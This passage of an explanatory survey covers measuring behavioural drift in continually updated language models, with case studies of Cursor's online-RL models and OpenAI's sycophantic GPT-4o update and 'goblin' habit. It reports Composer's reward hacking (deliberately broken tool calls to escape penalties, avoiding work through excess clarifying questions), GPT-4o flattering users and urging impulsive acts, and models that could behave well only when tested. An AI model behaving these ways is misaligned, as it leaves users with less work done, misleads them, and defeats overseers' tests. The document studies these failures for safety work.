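Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled with different dates. Providers can also change a model without changing its name. To detect this, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return. Some providers also report log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its likeliest next tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next even when the model is the same, partly because the calculation depends on which other requests the server is handling. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over a batch of replies and compares two batches:

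S = (1/n)·Σ|ā_i − ā′_i|

Here n is the number of different tokens, and ā_i and ā′_i are the averages for token i in the earlier and later batches. To judge whether S is large, a program pools the replies, splits them at random many times and recalculates S for each split. If few random splits give a value as high as the original S, the model has probably changed.

In experiments on open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Adapters were harder to detect because they change the model less. In one small model, 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights only about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

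The researchers then checked 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for over four months, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers contacted four providers, but none gave details.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect changes in a model from its output text alone. Only 23% of the hosted models they could reach through OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, reported log probabilities. Their method uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely token, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the same token appears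 every time. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will still produce the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, so the method combines five prompts. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 hosted models. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different model with 14 billion.

Both methods require few resources, and both respond to any change, including new chips or server software. This sensitivity is useful when the model is supposed to stay the same. If CodeBot updated its weights every night, the methods would detect a change every morning, which its customers would already expect. The customers would need to know how large the changes were and what kind of behaviour they affected.

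### Counting changed outcomes

A simple measure of size is the share of requests that two versions handle differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define it for consecutive versions t and t + 1 as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where x is a request drawn at random from those the system receives, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome under version t, such as answering, abstaining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. In practice, developers estimate D on a fixed set of test requests. If two versions handle 30 out of 1,000 differently, D is 3%.

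Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that D does not measure whether a change is for the better. It also does not detect changes in the content of an answer. If CodeBot answers a question with safe code in one version and unsafe code in the next, the outcome is "answer" both times and D is zero. They therefore recommend scoring correctness as well.

D can also be above zero when the model hasn't changed, because models choose their words partly at random. When Chen and colleagues gave each version of GPT-3.5 their opinion poll twice, the March version's answers differed on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the model's opinions changed. That is clearly a real difference, but a D of 3% on the same poll could have been chance.

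Average correctness, like average loss, can hide improvements and regressions that cancel out. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) separates the net change in accuracy from churn, a measure of how much behaviour changed in either direction. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) counts negative flips, answers the old version got right and the new one got wrong, as a share of all the answers the old version got right.

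These measures can differ widely. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every change was between a right answer and a wrong one, 8.2% of all answers went from right to wrong and 4.0% went from wrong to right. Since 86.6% of the answers were right at first, the negative flip rate would be 8.2/86.6, or 9.5%, more than twice the fall in accuracy.

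### Two hundred small updates

D compares each version only with the one before it, so a long series of small changes can look harmless. Suppose CodeBot gives a yes-or-no outcome on each of 1,000 test requests, such as whether to comply, and every nightly update flips a random 0.5% of them. Each night about five outcomes change. An outcome differs from its value at release only if it has flipped an odd number of times. With a flip probability of p per update, the expected share that differ after k updates is

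½·(1 − (1 − 2p)^k)

For p = 0.005 and k = 200, (0.99)^200 is about 0.134, so the share is (1 − 0.134)/2, or about 43%. After less than seven months, about 433 of the 1,000 outcomes differ from those at release, although no single update changed more than a handful.

If the flips are not random, the first and last versions of CodeBot could differ on anywhere from none to all of the outcomes. The difference between them cannot exceed the sum of the differences between successive versions, which is 200 × 0.5%, or 100%. It would reach that limit if every update flipped five outcomes that no earlier update had touched. If the updates flipped the same five outcomes back and forth, there would be no difference after an even number of updates, such as 200.

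| Number of updates | New outcomes each time | Random outcomes | Same outcomes back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 50 | 25% | 19.7% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 43.3% | 0% |

D is 0.5% at every update in all three columns, so distinguishing them requires another measure, such as a comparison with the release version. That comparison is also less affected by noise. If CodeBot disagreed with itself on 2.8% of requests, two runs of one version would differ on about 28 outcomes, give or take 5, and the five extra flips from an update would be hard to notice. After ten random updates, about 73 outcomes would differ from the release, well outside that range. Real updates are unlikely to be random, since users' corrections push in particular directions, so changes might build up faster than in the middle column or partly undo one another.

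Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked how a regulator could approve updates automatically. Under one policy they considered, an update passes if it beats the currently approved version on at least one measure and is not worse on any other by more than a set margin.

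This lets a device get worse on both measures over successive updates. Suppose the margin is 2 points, and an update raises the share of sick patients detected by 0.5 points but lowers the share of healthy patients cleared by 2 points. That update passes. If the next update does the reverse, it passes too, and both measures are then 1.5 points lower than at the start.

Feng and colleagues call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials. Comparing every update with the original device limits how much worse an acceptable update can be, but it would let the device lose all its later improvements. Under either policy, repeated testing makes it more likely that a bad update will pass. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, a company that submits 14 bad ones has about an even chance of getting at least one through. In simulations, bio-creep was common under policies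 that ignored this problem. Policies that controlled errors across the whole series of tests reduced bio-creep and still approved most of the good updates.

Those policies assume that patients stay the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantees fail when the data change.

Software agents that modify themselves have the same problem. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) notes that updates that each pass a test can still cause failures as they accumulate. It proposes rerunning every past test case under the current rules and raising an alarm if any case has worsened by a set amount, even if others have improved. This catches only failures that the stored cases cover.

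### A test that reports its own precision

Most studies of drift don't report the smallest change they could have detected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) aims to fix this for disposition, meaning a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. One set of 30 questions tests whether the model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. A third set has 35 harmful requests. A separate language model labels each reply aligned or not aligned, and drift is the difference in the percentage of aligned replies between two versions of the tested model.

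To measure noise, Kaplan had every version answer every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is chance. On the questions about resources, the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, which is the 5% expected by chance. To measure the judge's share of the noise, Kaplan had it label 600 replies twice, and the labels matched 98.5% of the time. The judge accounted for 2–16% of the variability in a comparison, and the model's randomness accounted for most of the rest. More questions would therefore improve precision much more than a better judge would.

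Kaplan then created drift of known strength in two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each version, Kaplan trained an adapter on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, with a chosen share of the answers subtly harmful. The reference version was trained only on correct answers, so comparing against it isolates the effect of the harmful ones. Even training on correct answers changed the models, and Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points. A developer who wanted to know whether updates of any kind had weakened refusals would need to compare against the release version instead.

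The smallest change the test can detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, is 2.8 times the standard error. The table gives it in percentage points for comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no drift:

| Model | Turning down resources | Accepting oversight | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11–15 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 22–23 |
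| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 20–21 |

Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. If each of CodeBot's nightly updates moved its tendencies by half a point, detecting the effect of one update would take about 41 times as many questions as detecting a change of 3.2 points. That is more than 1,200 questions, each in six wordings. Changes in rare behaviour are also hard to detect. Kaplan calculates that telling a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

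The test's most serious failure involved reasoning, the text that some models write to work through a problem before they answer. These are the changes in Qwen's aligned rate on the questions about resources, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

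With reasoning on, the 75% version seemed almost unaffected, and the test's upper estimate for any hidden drift was about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights were 30 points less aligned. In another experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drift at this dose from 21 points to 5. Internal measurements of the 75% version, made with the code from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, had moved most of the way towards those of the fully harmful version. An outsider can learn much the same thing by running the test with reasoning on and off, if the provider allows it.

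Kaplan reports several other limits. Running the same model on different servers changed its score by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest drift the test can detect. Combining different tendencies into one score can hide a change. In a preliminary run, the average over seven tendencies showed no detectable drift, although the score on resources had fallen by about 18 points. The questions also look like test questions, so a model that deliberately behaved well in tests would pass.

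Using the same judge to score both versions cancels only some of the judge's biases, although Kaplan argues that it cancels them all. An error that shifts every score by the same amount does cancel, but a judge that misses some bad answers makes the drift look smaller. The judge that Kaplan used for medical advice labelled only 77% of known harmful answers as harmful, so when it labelled 54% of one version's answers harmful, the true figure was probably about 70%.

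The judge also has to stay the same, which is difficult over years of updates if it is itself a hosted model. Kaplan kept every reply, so a later judge could rescore both the old and new ones. This method is the most careful of those described here, but it is unproven on long chains of updates. Kaplan used it only on single rounds of deliberate fine-tuning in two small models.

### Testing an update before adopting it

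A company that builds on someone else's model has to decide whether to accept each update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, April 2026) proposes that companies treat the model like any other part of the software supply chain. The company first writes production contracts, which are measurable rules for what the model must do. It then groups its tests by type of risk, so that a gain in one group cannot hide a failure in another. A compatibility gate compares each group's score with its contract and blocks the update for review if any score falls short. For a coding assistant, the contract might require a 95% pass rate on database code, valid formatting in every structured output and no security violations.

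Chishti and colleagues tested seven of Anthropic's Claude models by hand with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. Database and login code stayed stable from model to model, but structured output often broke. For example, one model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. An overall average could have hidden this pattern. They also saw one model's database function pass every test one day and fail one the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another.

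So few runs are not enough to enforce the contracts in Chishti and colleagues' example. A model that passes a test 80% of the time will pass five times in a row about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the pass rate is above 95%, a company would need 59 passes in a row. Chishti and colleagues say that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that how to set them is an open problem.

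They also cite the fall from 52% to 10% in GPT-4's code as drift "without any version change", but Chen and colleagues compared two separately dated versions, and the code itself had probably improved. The episode still supports the case for contracts. A contract that required bare, runnable code would have blocked the June version, while one that tested only the code would have let it through. Which contract is right depends on what the company's software does with the reply.

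### When the questions go out of date

All these comparisons need a set of test questions, and any set soon becomes unsuitable for a system in use, partly because people start asking about different things. Feng and colleagues allow for this by writing a device's accuracy as m(f, P_t), which depends on both the model f and the patients P_t at time t. With a saved checkpoint, a developer can separate the effects of the two.

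Suppose CodeBot scores 80% on questions from January. In July, after six months of updates, it scores 82% on the January questions and 74% on new ones taken from that month's use. The fixed set shows a small improvement and the fresh set shows a decline. To explain the difference, the developer runs the saved January checkpoint on the July questions, and it scores 66%. The total change is then

74 − 80 = (74 − 66) + (66 − 80) = 8 − 14

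The January version scored 14 points lower on the fresh questions, and the updates recovered 8 of those points. The fixed set tests whether CodeBot can still do what it did in January, while the fresh set tests how well it handles what people want from it now. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both, and researchers can do something similar for pretraining with TiC-LM's monthly test sets.

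A fresh set of questions has its own bias when the model influences what people ask. If programmers stop giving CodeBot the tasks it does badly, those tasks disappear from the July questions and the score rises even though CodeBot hasn't improved. Feng and colleagues describe a related problem with a blood test for cancer. The result affects what doctors and patients do next, so it may become impossible to find out whether the prediction was right.

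Questions in a fixed test set can leak into training. Chen and colleagues used LeetCode's 50 newest easy problems because models might already have seen older ones. They published all their prompts and the models' answers, so developers may have trained later models on them. As Barez points out, a system that learns from use can also learn from the tests themselves, so questions can leak without being published.

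If a model's true score is s and it has memorised a random share m of the questions, its measured score is s + m·(1 − s). With a true score of 70% and a fifth of the questions memorised, it scores 76%. The extra six points would disappear on unseen questions.

Rewording old questions can reveal part of the problem. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own skills. With tests that required an exact match to stored outputs, the pass rate fell by 26.2 points on hidden, reworded tests, compared with 5.8 points with tests based on more general rules. In a talk on evaluating language models, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed the three hardest problems as sensitivity to wording, contamination (test material in the training data) and construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure).

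Keeping a fixed test set makes good statistical sense, despite the risk of leaks. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for checking new versions of text classifiers, reuses one test set for every version and stores it with a digital fingerprint so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. In a trial with four versions, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

Testing both versions of a model on the same questions prevents one from scoring higher just because it got easier questions. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions and scores of about 80%, the smallest change a developer could reliably detect is about 5 points. If both versions answer the same 1,000 questions, and 5% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the smallest reliably detectable change is about 2 points.

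Running the January checkpoint on the July questions gives the same precision on questions that are unlikely to have leaked. But outsiders can do this only while the provider keeps the old version available. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept its dated versions for just a few months.

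## Deployed systems that were updated from user feedback

Unlike outsiders, a provider can see which checkpoint wrote each reply and what the user did next. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has used this information to update the weights of two models several times a day. OpenAI updates its models less often, but it has published detailed accounts of two unwanted behaviors that its training produced. The two companies' accounts are the best public evidence on learning from use in deployed products, though each company chose what to include.

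### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, or over 400 million times a day. The next edit is often impossible to guess, and wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

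GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, handled this in 2022 with a separate filter. A small statistical model looked at 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor built the decision into Tab's reward instead. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

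0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises its reward will therefore show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.9 for an accepted suggestion and −0.1 for a rejected one would lower the threshold to 10%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

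The training method needs on-policy data. To find the change in the weights that raises the average reward J, the program estimates

∇J = E[R(s, a)·∇log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s. The average E has to be taken over actions chosen by the current model, so data collected before an update no longer match the model after it. Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions before the next update.

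One round of updating Tab takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If rounds ran without a break, there would be 12 to 16 a day, each with about 25 to 33 million requests. Tab would then pass 113 updates, the length of the TiC-LM chain, in less than ten days.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. The new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. That is a clear improvement for users, although pressing Tab shows that the programmer liked the code at that moment, not that it was correct. Jackson and colleagues don't mention any test of a Tab checkpoint before users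 receive it, or say whether the frequent updates continued once the new model became the default.

### Composer's five-hour loop

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf. Developers mainly train coding agents in simulated environments. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the agent is hard to simulate, so training conditions differ from real use. Training on real sessions removes that difference.

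Each round has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users.

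The whole round takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. The reward is still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of sessions to make progress. Jackson and colleagues expect that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. For Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or the margins of error. The results suggest that the process can improve a product, but they don't show how much one five-hour update contributes. If step 4 compares each checkpoint only with the one before it, bio-creep could go unnoticed.

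### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Both problems that Jackson and colleagues describe are examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward without doing what its developers wanted. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests that Composer sends to other programs to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer began to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward.

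Training could produce the broken calls without the model planning them, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. When Composer tries a hard task and fails, the negative reward makes a similar attempt less likely next time. Broken calls never receive this penalty, because their examples never reach the training program. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so when honest attempts become less likely, other actions, including broken calls, become more likely.

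Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. A task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, so a broken call that isn't counted, and so earns 0, is the better option. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than any attempt with some chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered this hack.

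The other problem was that Composer could avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which was harder to recognise because such questions are often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and altered the reward function to stabilise the rate.

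Tab can similarly avoid the penalty for a rejected suggestion by showing nothing, which earns zero. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back in this way, but when Composer avoided risk, it left work undone. Developers can't distinguish these cases by the reward alone, so they have to know how often the model should act.

Some measures of quality would even have improved. For example, an agent might make one edit on each of 1,000 tasks, 800 easy and 200 risky. If users keep 90% of the edits on easy tasks and 40% of those on risky ones, they keep 800 edits, or 80%. If the agent instead asks questions on every risky task and makes no edits there, users keep 720 of 800 edits, or 90%, but the agent completes less work. Nothing suggests that this explains Composer's A/B results, but judging such results also requires knowing how often the agent made an edit.

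### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data and turns them into rewards. But they argue that hacking is also "harder for the model to get away with", because people with work to do will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. If the reward captures what users want, they argue, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and every attempted hack reveals a flaw to fix.

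That argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both of Cursor's examples it did not. Cursor had discarded the examples that ended in a broken tool call, so the annoyance those users presumably felt could not affect training. The reward had encouraged the problem with clarifying questions, which Cursor found by monitoring the editing rate. A developer could monitor the same rate in a simulation.

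Live use involves real goals and gives the developer many signals besides the reward, such as complaints and deleted code. With so many users, a common problem should show up quickly, though users experience it before anyone fixes it. Cursor's claim is therefore reasonable for cheating that users dislike and that the company measures. It is much weaker for behaviour that users like but that is bad for them, because their reactions will reward it.

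### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in discrete rounds rather than continuously. It had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since releasing it in May 2024. Each involved new post-training and often combined many small changes that OpenAI had tested separately. During reinforcement learning, several signals score each response, for example on correctness, safety and appeal to users. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

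The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals of user approval give them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share w of the total weight, the scores are

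candid: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one when the weight w is above one third. If w starts at zero and one change raises it to 0.2, the candid reply still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size raises w to 0.4, and the flattering reply then scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The exact cause is uncertain because OpenAI did not publish its actual weights and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part".

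Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, including those of behaviour, but none of the tests it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than these vague doubts and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

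The A/B tests could not settle the matter because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. If people give flattering replies a thumbs-up, the ratings will favour flattery in training and then favour the flattering model in the test. Only the expert testers gave a warning, and their judgement did not depend on user ratings.

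OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had kept the earlier weights and everyone was using the same model. If each user's copy had learned separately, OpenAI would have needed an earlier checkpoint for every user.

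OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes give volunteers early access. It reported that stored memory had worsened the sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

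A year later, OpenAI reported that its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a stranger and mostly harmless problem. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward designed by OpenAI's developers, so the models did not learn it from user feedback. The case is still relevant because the behaviour spread from the setting where a developer rewarded it to settings where nobody did.

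The first clear sign that ChatGPT was overusing "goblin" and "gremlin" came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

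The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It found that creature words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a setting that prompted the model to be playful and undercut pretension. Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Their rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of other ChatGPT responses, which contained the remaining third.

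To find the source, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI then found that the words became more common during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. For instance, if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy responses, they might also triple from 0.01% to 0.03% of other responses.

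OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy setting to the rest of the model's behaviour. That is the most likely explanation, though another part of training that favoured creature words everywhere could produce the same pattern. The clearest test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and change nothing else, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a run.

The habit could also spread from one model to the next, because OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as fine-tuning examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

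In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also filtered creature words out of the training data and removed the reward that favoured goblins. But OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had outside that setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, where OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit.

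Removing the faulty reward was not enough once its effects had entered the data for the next model. A system that trains on its own recent output would have the same problem, but with hours between versions instead of months. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the goblins as an example of cross-contamination, in which changing one tendency unintentionally changes another, and as an analogue of what continual learning could do.

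### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

We can't tell from these accounts how often updates from user feedback go wrong. Jackson and colleagues give two examples of reward hacking, but they don't report the total number of hacks, how many checkpoints Cursor released, or how many checkpoints had each problem. At four checkpoints a day, a flaw that lasted a week would affect 28 checkpoints, which could count as one failure or 28 depending on the question being asked. The absence of reported hacks in Tab is weak evidence that there were none.

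The problems on record are also easy to notice. Flattery is obvious in conversation, a fall in editing shows up on a chart, and mentions of goblins are easy to count. A slight rise in insecure code, or in bad advice to a small group of users, might go unnoticed. The companies would also have less reason to publish more serious failures, or ones they couldn't explain.

In all four cases, the company released discrete checkpoints, each used by many people. Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint before users get it, and OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update and GPT-5.5. These cases therefore offer little evidence about how to manage a model whose weights change after every conversation, with no pause for testing.

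### Weight updates in products at the end of 2026

As of late 2026, the leading assistants personalise their answers mainly through stored memory. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. No large AI lab appears to have announced a general assistant whose weights change continuously or separately for each user.

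Cursor's process is still the best-documented case of frequent weight updates from use. The incident log *Cursor* on outages.live (2026) listed a fault in Composer 2.5 on 5 November 2026, so the model was in service then, but it is unclear whether Cursor still updates it every five hours. Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would make the process more like the separate CodeBots described earlier.

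Several start-ups sell a similar service to other companies. Trajectory, founded by former researchers from Google DeepMind, Apple, OpenAI and Meta, helps companies train their AI products on real interactions with users, according to WIRED's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*. In *The Platform for Continual Learning*, Trajectory promises customers that each of its regular updates will go through their own tests and approval before it reaches users. Cursor also pauses for testing before it releases an update.

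Engram, founded in 2025, trains models on information from individual customers. Its founders argue in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* for putting a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. But the company concluded from its latest experiments that it didn't need to retrain a model after every edit to its notes. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes*, published on 4 November 2026, reports that training adapters to use a fixed set of notes improved accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points. After 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, a model trained once on the original version still beat an untrained one. The weights can hold the skill of using notes, which changes slowly, while the facts stay in the notes.

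The closest thing to a continuously updated personal model is CLaaS, an open-source tool for people who run their own assistant on an open model. The user comments on a reply, and the tool uses the comment to update the model's weights before the next reply. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore use the technique, but that doesn't show that many people do or that it works well over thousands of updates.

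Two papers from November 2026 describe changing a model's weights without ordinary training. In *Weight Coding* (Subbian, 2026), an AI agent directly edited the weights of Pinterest's image-search system. In A/B tests with real users, the number of items each person saved from the edited source rose by 8.4–10.7%. The agent used evaluation results to choose its edits, so this was a new way for a developer to make updates, and the product did not learn by itself. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which an open model with 27 billion parameters examined its own graded answers and edited its own weights. It became 6.6 points more accurate on problems it had not seen. Its accuracy rose throughout eight consecutive sessions.

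The technology to update deployed models' weights therefore exists, and the main obstacle may be trust. In *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, Gradient Flow argues that companies first need good answers on privacy, forgetting, poisoned data, testing and rollback. It predicts that learning in the weights will start with high-volume, valuable work that provides clear feedback. Cursor fits this description well because Tab gets hundreds of millions of requests a day and a keypress shows whether the user accepted each suggestion. Feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour. With a legal or medical assistant, it might take months to establish whether the advice was right, and until then there would be little feedback beyond whether the user seemed pleased.

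## Memory, adapters and weight updates compared

A company that wants its assistant to learn from use can store the lessons as text, in an adapter, or in the model's own weights. Storing them as text leaves the weights that testers approved unchanged, but agents with frozen weights have still refused fewer harmful requests, and cheated more, after doing ordinary work and taking notes on it. Where the lessons are stored affects how easily people can reverse such problems more than it affects whether they occur.

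### How each kind of learning works

A text memory, such as CodeBot's notes file, leaves the weights θ alone and adds to what the model reads. With a larger store, a program searches for the entries most relevant to a request x and adds them to the input. If M(x) stands for those entries, the model draws its answer from

p_θ(· | x, M(x))

A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W:

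W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 32, B is 4,096 × 32 and A is 32 × 4,096, so together they hold 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Training changes only B and A, and their product can alter the matrix's output in at most 32 independent directions. A full weight update doesn't have this limit because it can change every entry of W.

Self-editing models write their own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. A program trains an adapter on the list, then tests the updated model with questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning rewards self-edits that raise the score, so the model gets better at writing material it can learn from.

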